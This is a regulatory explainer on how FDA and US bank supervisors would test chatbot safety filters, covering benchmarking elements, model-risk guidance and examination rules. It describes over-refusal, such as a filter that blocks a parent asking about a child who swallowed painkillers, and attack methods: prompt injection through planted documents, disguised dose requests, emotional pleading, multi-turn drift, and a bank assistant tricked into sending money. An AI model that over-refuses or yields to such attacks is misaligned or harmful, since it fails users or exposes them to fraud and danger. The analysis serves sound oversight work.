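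In January 2025 the FDA published wider draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, with recommendations for design, development, deployment and maintenance and for the contents of a marketing submission. The agency labelled the draft "not for implementation". Comments closed in April 2025, and the FDA had apparently not issued a final version by December 2026. The draft's cybersecurity section mentions inputs crafted to deceive a model. One group complained that the draft encouraged monitoring after sale without requiring it, while the American Medical Association liked the document and urged the FDA to finish it, according to RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*. A maker can use the draft as a sign of the agency's thinking but can't rely on it, and the FDA can't enforce it.

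### The 2026 discussion paper

The paper on generative AI devices that the FDA released on August 18, 2026 has even less force. It is not guidance and sets no expectations about evidence. The FDA also says the paper does not address whether the agency already has the legal authority for the approaches it describes. The paper includes 26 questions for the public, and the agency is still considering everything described below.

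The paper opens with a grid for judging each function's risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. Innolitics reports the FDA's examples, in which suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advice on adjusting insulin or on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even though the software only provides words. Among software that acts alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

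The hospital's chatbot would rank high on the scale of harm, and a disclaimer wouldn't lower its position on the other axis, because the FDA considers an instruction no less of an instruction when "talk to your doctor" is added. The agency would also judge a conversation by where it plausibly leads, since a chat that begins with general information can end in specific instructions. However, the law firm WSGR notes that the grid doesn't determine whether software is a device or what its risk class is. Covington adds that the FDA hasn't said how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

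The FDA is considering a way to judge whether a device works that resembles how doctors are trained and licensed. Medical boards can't test a doctor on every case she will meet, so they test a range of competencies and then supervise her in practice. Software would similarly go through "device benchmarking", done without patients, and then "clinical confirmation" in realistic or real use. Lenz regards these two steps as essentially verification and validation under new names. The maker would specify in advance the scope of testing, methods, scoring rules, expert judges and acceptance criteria, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

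The most important point for filters is that the maker would have to test the finished device as configured for patients. WSGR lists guardrails, prompts, retrieval and workflow among the factors that shape the device's performance. The maker could not leave out the filter and submit only the foundation model's safety scores, or rely on a filter's score from a public leaderboard.

The maker would select from ten benchmarking elements according to the device's intended use and risk. The table is based on Innolitics' summary.

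| Element | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| S.1 Safety-critical recognition and escalation | How soon the device sends a worsening patient to care; false reassurance; escalating too little or too much |
| S.2 Scope maintenance and boundary adherence | Adversarial prompting, prompt injection, emotional manipulation, drift out of scope over many turns; over-refusal |
| S.3 Calibration, uncertainty, clinical deferral | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
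| E.1 Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions, special patient groups |
| E.2 Information gathering and analysis | Follow-up questions, missed diagnoses, conclusions drawn too early |
| E.3 Quantitative and measurement analysis | Doses by weight and kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| E.4 Communication and comprehension | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language, users' excessive trust |
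| R.1 Robustness, reliability, reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases, order of inputs, long conversations |
| R.2 Subgroup performance | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy levels |
| A.1 Agentic competencies | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, human checks before irreversible actions |

### Attacks and ordinary variation in the proposed tests

A filter's resistance to attack would come under S.2. Testers of the hospital's chatbot might disguise a request for a prescription dose, or plant instructions in a document that the chatbot reads. They might plead with it while posing as a desperate relative. They might also start a long conversation about sleep habits and gradually steer it towards asking which tablets a patient should stop taking.

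Because over-refusal counts as a failure, a filter can't pass just by blocking too much. A filter that blocked every message containing a drug name would defeat many of these attempts, but it would also turn away a parent whose toddler has just swallowed painkillers. In filter terms, S.2 calls for both an attack success rate and a false-block rate, and a maker that reported only one would not have covered the element.

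S.2 also mixes deliberate attacks with behavior that isn't meant as an attack. A frightened patient may plead for an answer, and many conversations drift without anyone steering them. Both kinds belong in a safety test, but a device could handle ordinary drift well and prompt injection badly, and a single S.2 score would hide the difference. Reporting the results separately would take the maker almost no extra work.

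The word "benchmarking" is a bigger difficulty. WSGR explains that the FDA uses it for well-defined, published and reusable tests that measure performance at one point in time. For attacks, that means a static test, and published attack prompts quickly become less useful. In Young's study, Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on published prompts to 33.8% on new ones. Innolitics reports that the FDA recognises two weaknesses of public benchmarks: contamination, and saturation, where most products score so well that the test no longer separates them. One remedy under consideration is for independent organisations to keep test sets secret. This would stop developers from training on the prompts, but a fixed list still can't change approach after a refusal, as an attacker would.

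The proposals do leave room for better tests. The FDA contemplates tests that a maker writes for its own device, as well as simulated patients. A simulated patient that reads each reply and revises its next message could serve as an adaptive attacker. But the published accounts of S.2 include no attack budget or passing mark, so two makers could both say they had tested S.2 even if one stopped after ten attempts per forbidden request and the other after ten thousand.

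R.1 covers robustness in ordinary use. The advice should not change meaningfully if a patient writes "tightness in chest since lunch" instead of "my chest feels tight", mentions her age at the end instead of the beginning, or sends the same message twice. Innolitics' summary places attacks in a different element, so a maker could not properly offer R.1 results as proof of adversarial robustness.

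The raw results of R.1 can still help with S.2. Suppose the chatbot gives a forbidden dose once in every 50 times it receives a particular question. This is 98% consistency under R.1, but someone who sends the question 50 times has about a 64% chance of getting the dose (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), if the attempts are independent. The maker should therefore record each rare failure as well as the average.

The FDA is also considering a requirement that the experts who grade test answers be independent of both the device maker and the model developer. The same requirement would apply to a language model used as a grader. That matters a good deal for attack tests, which produce too many transcripts for clinicians to read. Innolitics, which has promoted automated grading since 2024 and sells the service, argues that the maker should check such a grader against a sample that people have graded. Its advice is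 still sound, because a grader that misses a dose included in a polite refusal would make the filter seem stronger than it is.

### Clinical confirmation and monitoring after sale

Benchmark scores may not predict what happens when real patients use a device, so the FDA describes five ways to find out. The maker could run the device on past patients' messages, or run it in a live clinic without showing anyone its output. It could also use trained actors as standardised patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or conduct a prospective study. Each method generally exposes patients more, and gives more rigorous evidence, than the one before. The agency says not every device would need a prospective study.

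Past messages and silent running will rarely reveal a determined attacker, especially before launch, when nobody has had a reason to attack the product. Actors are more promising, because a hospital could ask some to play a patient with chest pain and others to play someone who wants a prescription dose and keeps asking after being refused. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the FDA had this in mind, but it would only require giving the actors different instructions.

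For open-ended answers, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician, but it has not settled how many cases a study would need and is asking the public. The median clinician is a reasonable benchmark for advice about a rash but a poor one for resistance to attack, because a triage nurse would notice a caller who tried a thousand slightly different wordings in one night, and software might not.

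The proposal likely to matter most to makers is one the FDA is still considering, which would accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, or use statistics to detect declining performance. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, strongly favours the proposal. It argues that a premarket study captures one version of a product months before launch, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Lenz is more sceptical that it will happen. Earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to settle some questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option.

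For filters, monitoring after launch can supplement an attack test before launch but is a bad substitute for one. Monitoring is useful because attack methods change quickly. An attack test from six months before launch is weak evidence about how well the filter works today, and a filter can become less effective without any change to the product because attackers have learned more. But reviewing a random sample of conversations is a poor way to find attacks. If the chatbot has 100,000 conversations in a month, 20 of which contain a successful attack, and clinicians review 500 at random, there is about a 90% chance that they will see none of the attacks. Reviewers would do better to concentrate on suspicious conversations, such as those in which a user got several refusals and then a long answer. Even then, the first successful attack after launch may injure someone.

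### What commenters want

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from the professional society for regulatory specialists. Much of the dispute about test methods is over whether to give a device a general test or one specific to its task.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues for testing software on specific clinical tasks under defined conditions of use. The Chamber, whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, objects to the idea of "competency" because it implies that software has human-like general ability. It wants the FDA to develop its standards with industry and standards bodies, and fears that a grid with sharp boundaries would encourage makers to design products around the boundaries instead of the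 risks. Innolitics prefers a common examination, which would let reviewers compare scores across products.

The Chamber is right that a hospital would learn little from a general score on attack tests. The hospital needs to know whether its own chatbot can be made to break its own rules on doses and records, and no shared test will contain those rules. But the Chamber's wording could leave out attacks entirely. Its examples of tasks are gathering information, assessing a patient, choosing treatments, recognising when to escalate and responding to new information. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot is hardly using it under intended conditions, so a maker could argue that attacks fall outside the test. The FDA would have a good reply, because ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, requires makers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use,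 and jailbreaking is foreseeable for any chatbot offered to the public in 2026.

Commenters also disagree about who should be responsible for the results. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance because, the groups argue, makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. This argument is stronger for the model and the filter than for the local set-up, because a maker can't easily test a rule that the hospital added after installation.

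When the FDA asked in 2025 how to track AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting and device companies wanted no new requirements, Healthcare Dive reported. Positions had been similar in earlier consultations. On generative AI, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology said that the agency needed to update its pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). Existing powers may well let the FDA ask for an attack test, for instance through special controls, but they don't define what test would be sufficient.

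### Would the FDA review the hospital's filter?

The answer depends on what the hospital's chatbot does and what its maker claims it does. The table applies the rules to five versions of the chatbot. The classifications are likely but not certain, because the FDA decides each case based on the product's details.

| What the chatbot does | Likely status | Would the FDA review the filter? |
|---|---|---|
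| Books appointments and explains bills | Not a device | No |
| Gives general tips on sleep and exercise | Usually not a device | No |
| Suggests options to a nurse, with reasons she can check | Possibly excluded as decision support | Not if the exclusion applies |
| Tells patients whether to go to the emergency department | Probably a device, though the FDA may choose not to enforce | Only if the FDA requires a submission |
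| Tells patients how to adjust their insulin | Device, with severe consequences if wrong | Yes, as part of the device |

The fourth version, the hospital's symptom chatbot, is the least certain case. Its purpose is medical and its users are patients, so the exclusion for decision support does not apply. But in its 2022 policy on device software, the FDA said it did not intend to enforce its requirements for simple symptom checkers, including questionnaires that recommend a type of health facility. The agency had fixed questionnaires in mind, and a language model that can write anything is a different product. A maker could still try to rely on that policy, and might succeed until the FDA says otherwise.

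If the FDA does require a submission, it would review the filter as a component of the chatbot. The filter's vendor would probably not need clearance for a general-purpose product that it also sells to airlines and shops. The chatbot's maker would have to show that the whole product was safe with the filter in place. Arnold & Porter lists guardrails among the components whose later changes concern the FDA. The review might still not cover everything the hospital relies on the filter to do. None of the ten elements is specifically about privacy, although an injection that extracted another patient's record might count under S.2. The review would also largely exclude appointment booking, except where it affected the medical function.

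A good filter may help a product avoid review. Suppose a maker describes its chatbot as a source of general information and uses a filter to stop it from giving personal medical advice. If the FDA accepts that description, it will not check the filter that makes the description credible. The Chamber asked the FDA to clarify that safeguards should not by themselves decide whether a function is a device. That also seems right for safety, because otherwise a maker could use an untested filter to avoid the attack test.

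Many companies already try to keep their products outside FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with companies concentrating on administrative work until the agency clarifies its requirements. Some plainly medical products also reach patients without premarket review. An FDA pilot called TEMPO exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One of them, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent. Commercial chatbots, which many people consult about their mental health, are currently outside the agency's remit.

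## What did SR 11-7 ask of banks, and what do supervisors ask now?

A US bank can generally offer its customers a chatbot without asking any agency to review it first. Examiners look at it later, along with the bank's loans, accounts and computer systems. The important question for the chatbot's safety filter is therefore what testing they expect the bank to have done by then. Three federal agencies do most of this work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share federal supervision of state-chartered banks. For fifteen years, their main guidance on statistical models was a letter called SR 11-7. In April 2026 they replaced it with SR 26-2, which excludes generative AI.

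### What counted as a model in 2011

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7, *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in April 2011. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that withdrew it. SR 11-7 covered model risk management, which is how a bank develops, validates, monitors and governs its quantitative models. Banks used such models to decide who got a mortgage, what a bond was worth and how much capital to hold against losses, and a mistake in one model could affect thousands of decisions before anyone noticed.

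The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be qualitative, even expert judgement, as long as the output was quantitative. The standard example is credit scoring, which turns a customer's income and payment history into an estimated chance of default.

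A small classifier that screens messages to the bank's assistant fits this description quite well, since it takes in a message and outputs a score. A keyword list doesn't estimate anything, so few validators would have called it a model. A language model used as a judge was debatable, because its output is a word, "safe" or "unsafe", but it produces that word by calculating probabilities.

SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. Those consequences included financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to a bank's reputation. The agencies traced the risk mainly to errors in a model and to the use of a sound model for something it was not built to do. The second cause is easy to overlook with filters. A bank that buys a good detector of hate speech and relies on it to stop improper transfers has a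 model risk problem even if the detector works as advertised.

The main remedy was "effective challenge", which means critical review of a model by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes. SR 11-7 said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. Suppose the reviewer of the assistant's filter reports to the head of digital banking, whose bonus depends on the launch date. That reviewer has little incentive to find faults. A reviewer from the credit department may be independent but not know how people jailbreak chatbots. And if management can receive a critical review and launch the assistant anyway, the reviewer has no influence.

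### What validation would have meant for the assistant's filter

SR 11-7 asked banks to validate models before use and review each one at least once a year, with more rigour for more important models. Validation had three parts: an evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

Conceptual soundness concerns whether the design makes sense and whether evidence supports it. For the assistant's input classifier, a validator would review how the developers chose and labelled the training messages, and why they set the blocking threshold at, for example, 0.8 instead of 0.6. She would also check whether the training messages covered the bank's own rules, such as the ban on recommending particular investments. SR 11-7 also recommended sensitivity analysis, in which the validator makes small changes to the inputs and checks that the outputs change no more than expected.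 If "What's in my mum's account?" scored 0.9 and the same question with "mother" scored 0.3, the classifier would be unstable. The guidance also recommended testing models with extreme inputs to find where they stop working.

Monitoring checks whether a model still works as products, customers and conditions change. For a safety filter, this would include process verification, which would check that every message reaches the filter, including messages from an old version of the mobile app. It would also include benchmarking, which in banking means comparing a model with an alternative. (The FDA uses the same word for a published, reusable test.) The bank could run a second filter on the same messages and investigate the disagreements. SR 11-7 also asked banks to analyse overrides, the cases in which staff set aside a model's output. If service staff released 300 of the 1,000 messages that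 the filter blocked in a month, the bank should find out whether the filter was too strict or the staff too lenient.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. If a credit model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 4% did, the model needs work. This comparison is harder for a filter, because nothing later reveals the right verdict on each message. Reviewers can read the blocked messages and count the legitimate ones. But the harmful messages it missed are among those it passed, most of which nobody reads again, and the people who sent them have no reason to report them. The bank would therefore have to send the filter test messages for which it already knows the right verdict.

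A validator could have included an attack test in this scheme, either as a test with extreme inputs or as a source of outcomes to analyze. But SR 11-7 set no attack budget or passing mark, and a bank that tested its filter only with typical customer messages could still report that it had completed all three parts.

### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies issued new guidance. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2 and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13, but the text is the same. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced both SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The OCC also withdrew its handbook booklet on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

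Validation still consists of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring, and effective challenge means nearly the same as before. The table shows the main differences that affect whether a filter is covered.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
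| Definition of a model | A quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates | The same, but the method must be "complex"; simple arithmetic and rule-based software are excluded |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences of decisions based on incorrect or misused outputs | Adverse financial consequences associated with models |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
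| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if it uses many complex models or does business unusual for a community bank. A $5 billion bank whose only advanced system is a rented chatbot would probably meet neither condition.

The new definition of model risk adds the word "financial", which could matter a good deal for the assistant. Someone might trick it into telling a man how much money his former wife has and where she has been spending it, which could put her in danger even if the bank loses nothing. Under the 2011 definition this was plainly an adverse consequence, and SR 11-7 named reputational damage as one of the harms. Under the 2026 definition, someone would have to point to a fine, compensation or lost business. The narrowing may be less severe than it looks, because the definition does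 not specify whose finances must suffer, so a customer's stolen savings might count. The introduction to SR 26-2 also mentions "other types of risk events" after its list of financial ones. The new text keeps the idea that a sound model can carry high risk if a bank misuses it.

Two of the less noticeable passages would suit filters well. Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but in one passage the agencies accept that an urgent business need may force a bank to use a model earlier, with limits on its use or closer monitoring until it is validated. A bank that had to retrain its classifier within a day of a new jailbreak could rely on this. The other passage covers aggregate risk, which grows when several models share assumptions, data or methods. If the assistant and its filter run on the same foundation model, a validator who examined them separately could miss a shared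 weakness.

SR 26-2 also states that non-compliance with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote to that sentence cites the agencies' 2021 regulations on the role of guidance, which already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from SR 11-7. The change is therefore greater in tone than in law. SR 11-7 repeatedly used the word "should", while SR 26-2 mostly describes what "sound practice" involves.

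How much weight such guidance carries is disputed. An opinion article in American Banker points out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act even though it was labeled guidance. That act governs which agency documents must go to Congress before taking effect, so the finding doesn't prove that SR 11-7 was binding on banks. But the article is probably right that banks treated it as an expectation, and they may treat parts of SR 26-2 the same way.

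### The four kinds of filter under SR 26-2

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving," but say its principles apply to other AI models. Agentic AI means systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as an assistant that can move money. The agencies do not define either term or mention safety filters. The table is an interpretation of the text, not the position of any agency.

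| Kind of filter | Does SR 26-2 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list or fixed rules | Apparently not | Deterministic software with no statistical theory behind it |
| Small trained classifier | Perhaps | Non-generative AI that turns a message into a score |
| Language model used as a judge | Apparently not | A generative model, even though it only gives verdicts |
| The chat model's own refusals | No | Part of a generative model |

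The case for coverage is strongest for the classifier, but a bank could dispute it in at least two ways. It could argue that a compact text classifier isn't "complex", or that the filter is part of the assistant, which is generative AI, so the whole system is excluded. The second argument is more serious, because a filter has no purpose apart from the system it protects. But the footnote excludes generative "models", not every component connected to one, and the classifier doesn't generate anything.

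Even a covered classifier might receive little attention. SR 26-2 lets a bank decide that a model is immaterial, based on its exposure (how much the output matters to business decisions) and its purpose. The bank may then only need to identify the model and monitor whether it becomes more important. The guidance gives portfolio size as an example measure of exposure. A filter has no portfolio, so a validator used to credit models could easily give it the lowest priority. However, the agencies generally consider a model riskier if its purpose is to help a bank meet regulatory requirements, and that is arguably the purpose of a filter that stops the assistant from disclosing customers' records.

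Language models used as judges are harder to classify than the table suggests. Some developers alter a language model so that it produces only a score, and without a definition of generative AI, it is hard to say whether the result still qualifies. Products that write their verdicts as text are easier to classify. In Young's tests, two of them sometimes answered the harmful request instead of judging it, which is clearly generative behaviour.

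The bank's assistant might use all four kinds of filter at once. If this reading is right, a validator following SR 26-2 would examine the classifier and could stop there, learning its miss rate but not the attack success rate of the whole system. The guidance would exclude the check that compares each transfer with the bank's limits because it is rule-based software, although that check does more than any other part to protect customers' money. A bank could also remove its filter from the guidance's scope by replacing a classifier with a language model, without making customers any safer.

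In the same footnote, the agencies say that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide the controls on any tool outside the guidance. Two opinion articles in American Banker stress this duty. One is titled *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. The other approves of the exclusion, on the grounds that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment, but criticises the agencies for removing a framework without replacing it. Its writer expects examiners to keep asking banks how they test generative AI and who challenges the results.

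### The OCC's framework for examiners

For generative AI, the closest thing to a replacement for SR 11-7 is the OCC's *Super Intelligence*, a framework published on November 4, 2026. The OCC uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, together with their promise and growing capabilities. Despite its title, the framework covers a bank's customer assistant as much as any more advanced system. The new term follows an executive order from the autumn of 2026. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

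James M. Gallagher, the OCC's chief national bank examiner, signed the bulletin, so examiners have good reason to take it seriously. But it creates no duties for banks and contains no enforceable standards. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC describes it as a resource for examiners and does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. The OCC issued it without the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

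A footnote connects the new framework with SR 26-2. The OCC regards the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the principles in Bulletin 2026-13 apply to non-generative and non-agentic ones. An examiner at a national bank might therefore use the bulletin for the classifier and the new framework for the language model that checks the same message.

The two documents also sort systems differently. SR 26-2 starts with the technique, while the framework recommends looking at the consequences of failure. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. By that standard, the rule-based check on transfers, which SR 26-2 seems to exclude, is among the parts of the assistant that deserve the closest attention.

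The framework has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The OCC defines the control pillar as identifying controls that may prevent unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions, which fairly describes a safety filter. The assurance pillar covers evidence that such controls continue to work, so an examiner who wanted to see attack tests could naturally raise the subject there.

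The first component covers purpose and permitted use. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explains that a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, what data it may read, what actions it may take and when a person should review or suspend it. For the assistant, this would be the written policy that the filter enforces, which testers need to determine which answers count as failures.

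The next step is to classify risk, using factors that include the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers, the sensitivity of the data, and how much the system can do without a person. The OCC adds an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. These factors would give the assistant's functions quite different ratings. Explaining how to order a new card would rank low. Reading out a balance would rank higher, because nobody can take back a disclosure. Transferring money to a new payee at the customer's request would probably rank highest, particularly if the payment is instant. A bank that gave the whole assistant a single rating would test either the card questions too much or the transfers too little.

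The component on model risk partly reverses the exclusion in SR 26-2. The OCC suggests that certain principles of model risk management may be instructive for developing, using, validating, governing and monitoring generative AI. A bank may adjust the frequency, scope and independence of this work depending on the consequences of failure. The OCC also mentions how fast a system changes, whether it gives the same answer twice, and whether it relies on a vendor's continuously updated model. All of these apply to the assistant. If its foundation model changes every few weeks, an annual validation will mostly cover versions customers no longer use.

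On cybersecurity, Morrison Foerster reports that a bank may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and its access to tools as part of the "attack surface", the set of places where an attacker could get in or do damage. This is useful for planning tests because permissions affect how much a fraudster can gain by injecting instructions. He gains little if the assistant can only read the bank's public web pages, but a great deal if it has access to payments, even with the same filter and the same score on every list of prompts. Cutting permissions may therefore reduce the harm more cheaply than improving the filter.

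The OCC also suggests that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm, as well as average performance. On that basis, an examiner could ask about adversarial as well as ordinary robustness.

Under the framework, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing depend on how material the use is. The resilience component suggests that banks may test how they would detect, contain and suspend a failing system. It also mentions outside AI agents that deal with the bank through its own channels. A bank's assistant may soon interact with customers' software, and a threat model that includes only human users would miss those interactions.

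Nearly every suggestion in the framework uses "may" or "could". An examiner can cite the framework to explain why she is asking a national bank how it tested its filter against attackers, but a bank that ran no such test has not broken any rule in the framework.

### State examiners and current practice

Most US banks have a state charter and are not supervised by the OCC. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of the country's banks. That is a share of banks, not of assets, and many of these banks are small. In September 2026 the umbrella group for the state agencies, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI. SR 26-2 mostly leaves small banks to their own practices, so the playbook may be their most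 specific indication of what an examiner will want to see. Like the OCC's framework, it is optional material for examiners and does not set a test that banks must pass.

Examiners had started asking about AI well before either document appeared. Tolomia (2026), citing a Reuters report based on three people with knowledge of the matter, writes that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination. They ask in writing and in person, and they question banks closely about higher-risk uses such as lending, checking customers' identities and screening for sanctions. So far the agencies have treated this mainly as fact-finding and have not required particular practices. The higher-risk uses named in the report don't include customer assistants, though an assistant that can move money seems to belong with them.

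Fact-finding can still influence banks, because a bank that has to describe its attack tests in writing may decide to run some. But answers to open-ended questions are hard to compare unless examiners also ask for the threat model and the attack budget. For example, "red-teaming" (having people attack a system to find weaknesses) can mean an afternoon's work by two employees or a month's work by specialists.

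Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, even though recent federal guidance did not set rules. This is fairly convincing for documents, governance and independent review, because SR 11-7 gave examiners fifteen years of practice in asking who had challenged a model and what changed as a result. That practice helps less in judging whether an attack test was hard enough.

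When the agencies issued SR 26-2 in April, they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" about model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request asks the public for facts and opinions but does not change any rules. The OCC repeated the plan in a May report on risks to banks, and the law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the answers may inform future supervisory expectations. It is unclear whether the agencies have since issued the request. It would be a good opportunity to ask banks for their attack success rates and the budgets used to measure them, since the published evidence on bank assistants comes mostly from laboratories and security vendors.

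### When a weak filter can bring formal criticism

SR 26-2 explicitly preserves the agencies' power to act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. The quoted phrase comes from a federal statute and had no binding definition in regulation for decades, until the OCC and the FDIC defined it in a rule they finalised on August 27, 2026. The rule took effect on November 2, two days before the OCC published its framework on AI.

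The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) sets a demanding standard for calling a practice unsafe or unsound. As Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) explains, the practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also either have already materially harmed the bank's financial condition or be likely, if it continues, to cause such harm or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

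The rule sets a similar standard for a "matter requiring attention", the formal notice in which examiners tell a bank to correct a problem. Examiners may also issue one for a violation of banking laws or regulations, and the two agencies will tailor their criticism to a bank's size, complexity and activities (Morgan Lewis, 2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

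A weak filter may cause far too little financial harm to meet the financial test. Suppose a bank has $40 billion in assets and $4 billion in capital, and fraudsters use prompt injection to make its assistant send them $2 million before the bank notices and switches off transfers. The theft may badly hurt the affected customers, but the loss is 0.05% of the bank's capital, and few people would call that material harm to its financial condition. Examiners who learned before the theft that 30 of 100 test attacks had succeeded would have an even weaker case, because no money had yet been lost.

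To meet the standard, they would need to show that the flaw could cause losses on a much larger scale. A 30% success rate in an attack test does not measure the scale of possible losses. The test report would come much closer to meeting the standard if it showed that one planted document could affect every customer who asked about it, that the assistant could send up to $10,000 per customer without human approval, and that the bank would need two days to notice.

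Examiners can probably use the legal ground more easily. An assistant that reveals customers' balances may put the bank in breach of privacy or data security rules, even if the cost is small. Some financial firms must also commission penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into their systems, and a firm that skipped a required test would have broken a rule even if nobody had attacked it. But examiners may find no specific rule to cite if the filter fails to stop poor advice about fraud or blocks customers who are trying to report a scam.

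Supporters of the new limits want examiners to concentrate on risks that could bring down a bank and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. This argument has some merit for AI, because an examiner could easily fill a report with findings about missing signatures on a chatbot's inventory form without checking whether anyone had tried to break the chatbot. The drawback is that more depends on the banks themselves. Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, describes the rule as raising the bar for formal criticism and giving banks more of the responsibility for managing downside risk.

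Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged federal regulators to scrap the recent limits on bank examiners, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep ahead of risks from AI. Filters are a good example of the senator's concern. A weakness in a filter usually costs least to fix before criminals find it, but at that stage the bank has lost nothing and a material loss is hardest to prove. Examiners can still recommend a fix then, and a sensible bank would probably make it. A bank that disagreed could decline, unless the examiners could show a breach of law or a likely loss large enough to threaten its finances.

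## Which rules already require tests by simulated attackers?

Some computer security rules already require firms to have their own systems attacked, usually in a penetration test. Financial regulators in New York and the European Union require these tests, and the FDA recommends that medical device makers submit test results before sale. The drafters were probably thinking mainly of networks and databases, but some of the wording is broad enough to cover a chatbot's safety filter. Examiners who want a bank to fix a weak filter are in a stronger position if the bank has broken a rule.

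### Medical devices

Section 524B of the US device law has applied since March 2023 to "cyber devices". The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines these as devices that include software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. A symptom chatbot in a patient portal would easily meet the definition, as long as it is a medical device and its maker has to file a submission.

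The maker must give the FDA a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale. It must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. It must release patches on a regular cycle for known unacceptable weaknesses, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks.

The statute doesn't mention penetration tests, but it lets the government add requirements by regulation to demonstrate that a device is secure. The FDA could therefore probably require attack tests for cyber devices without a new act of Congress, at least for attacks that count as cybersecurity threats.

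The details are currently in guidance. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on February 3, says that security controls need testing beyond standard software verification and validation. A standard test of a login page checks that it accepts the right password and rejects a wrong one. Testers also have to try things the designer never considered, because an attacker will.

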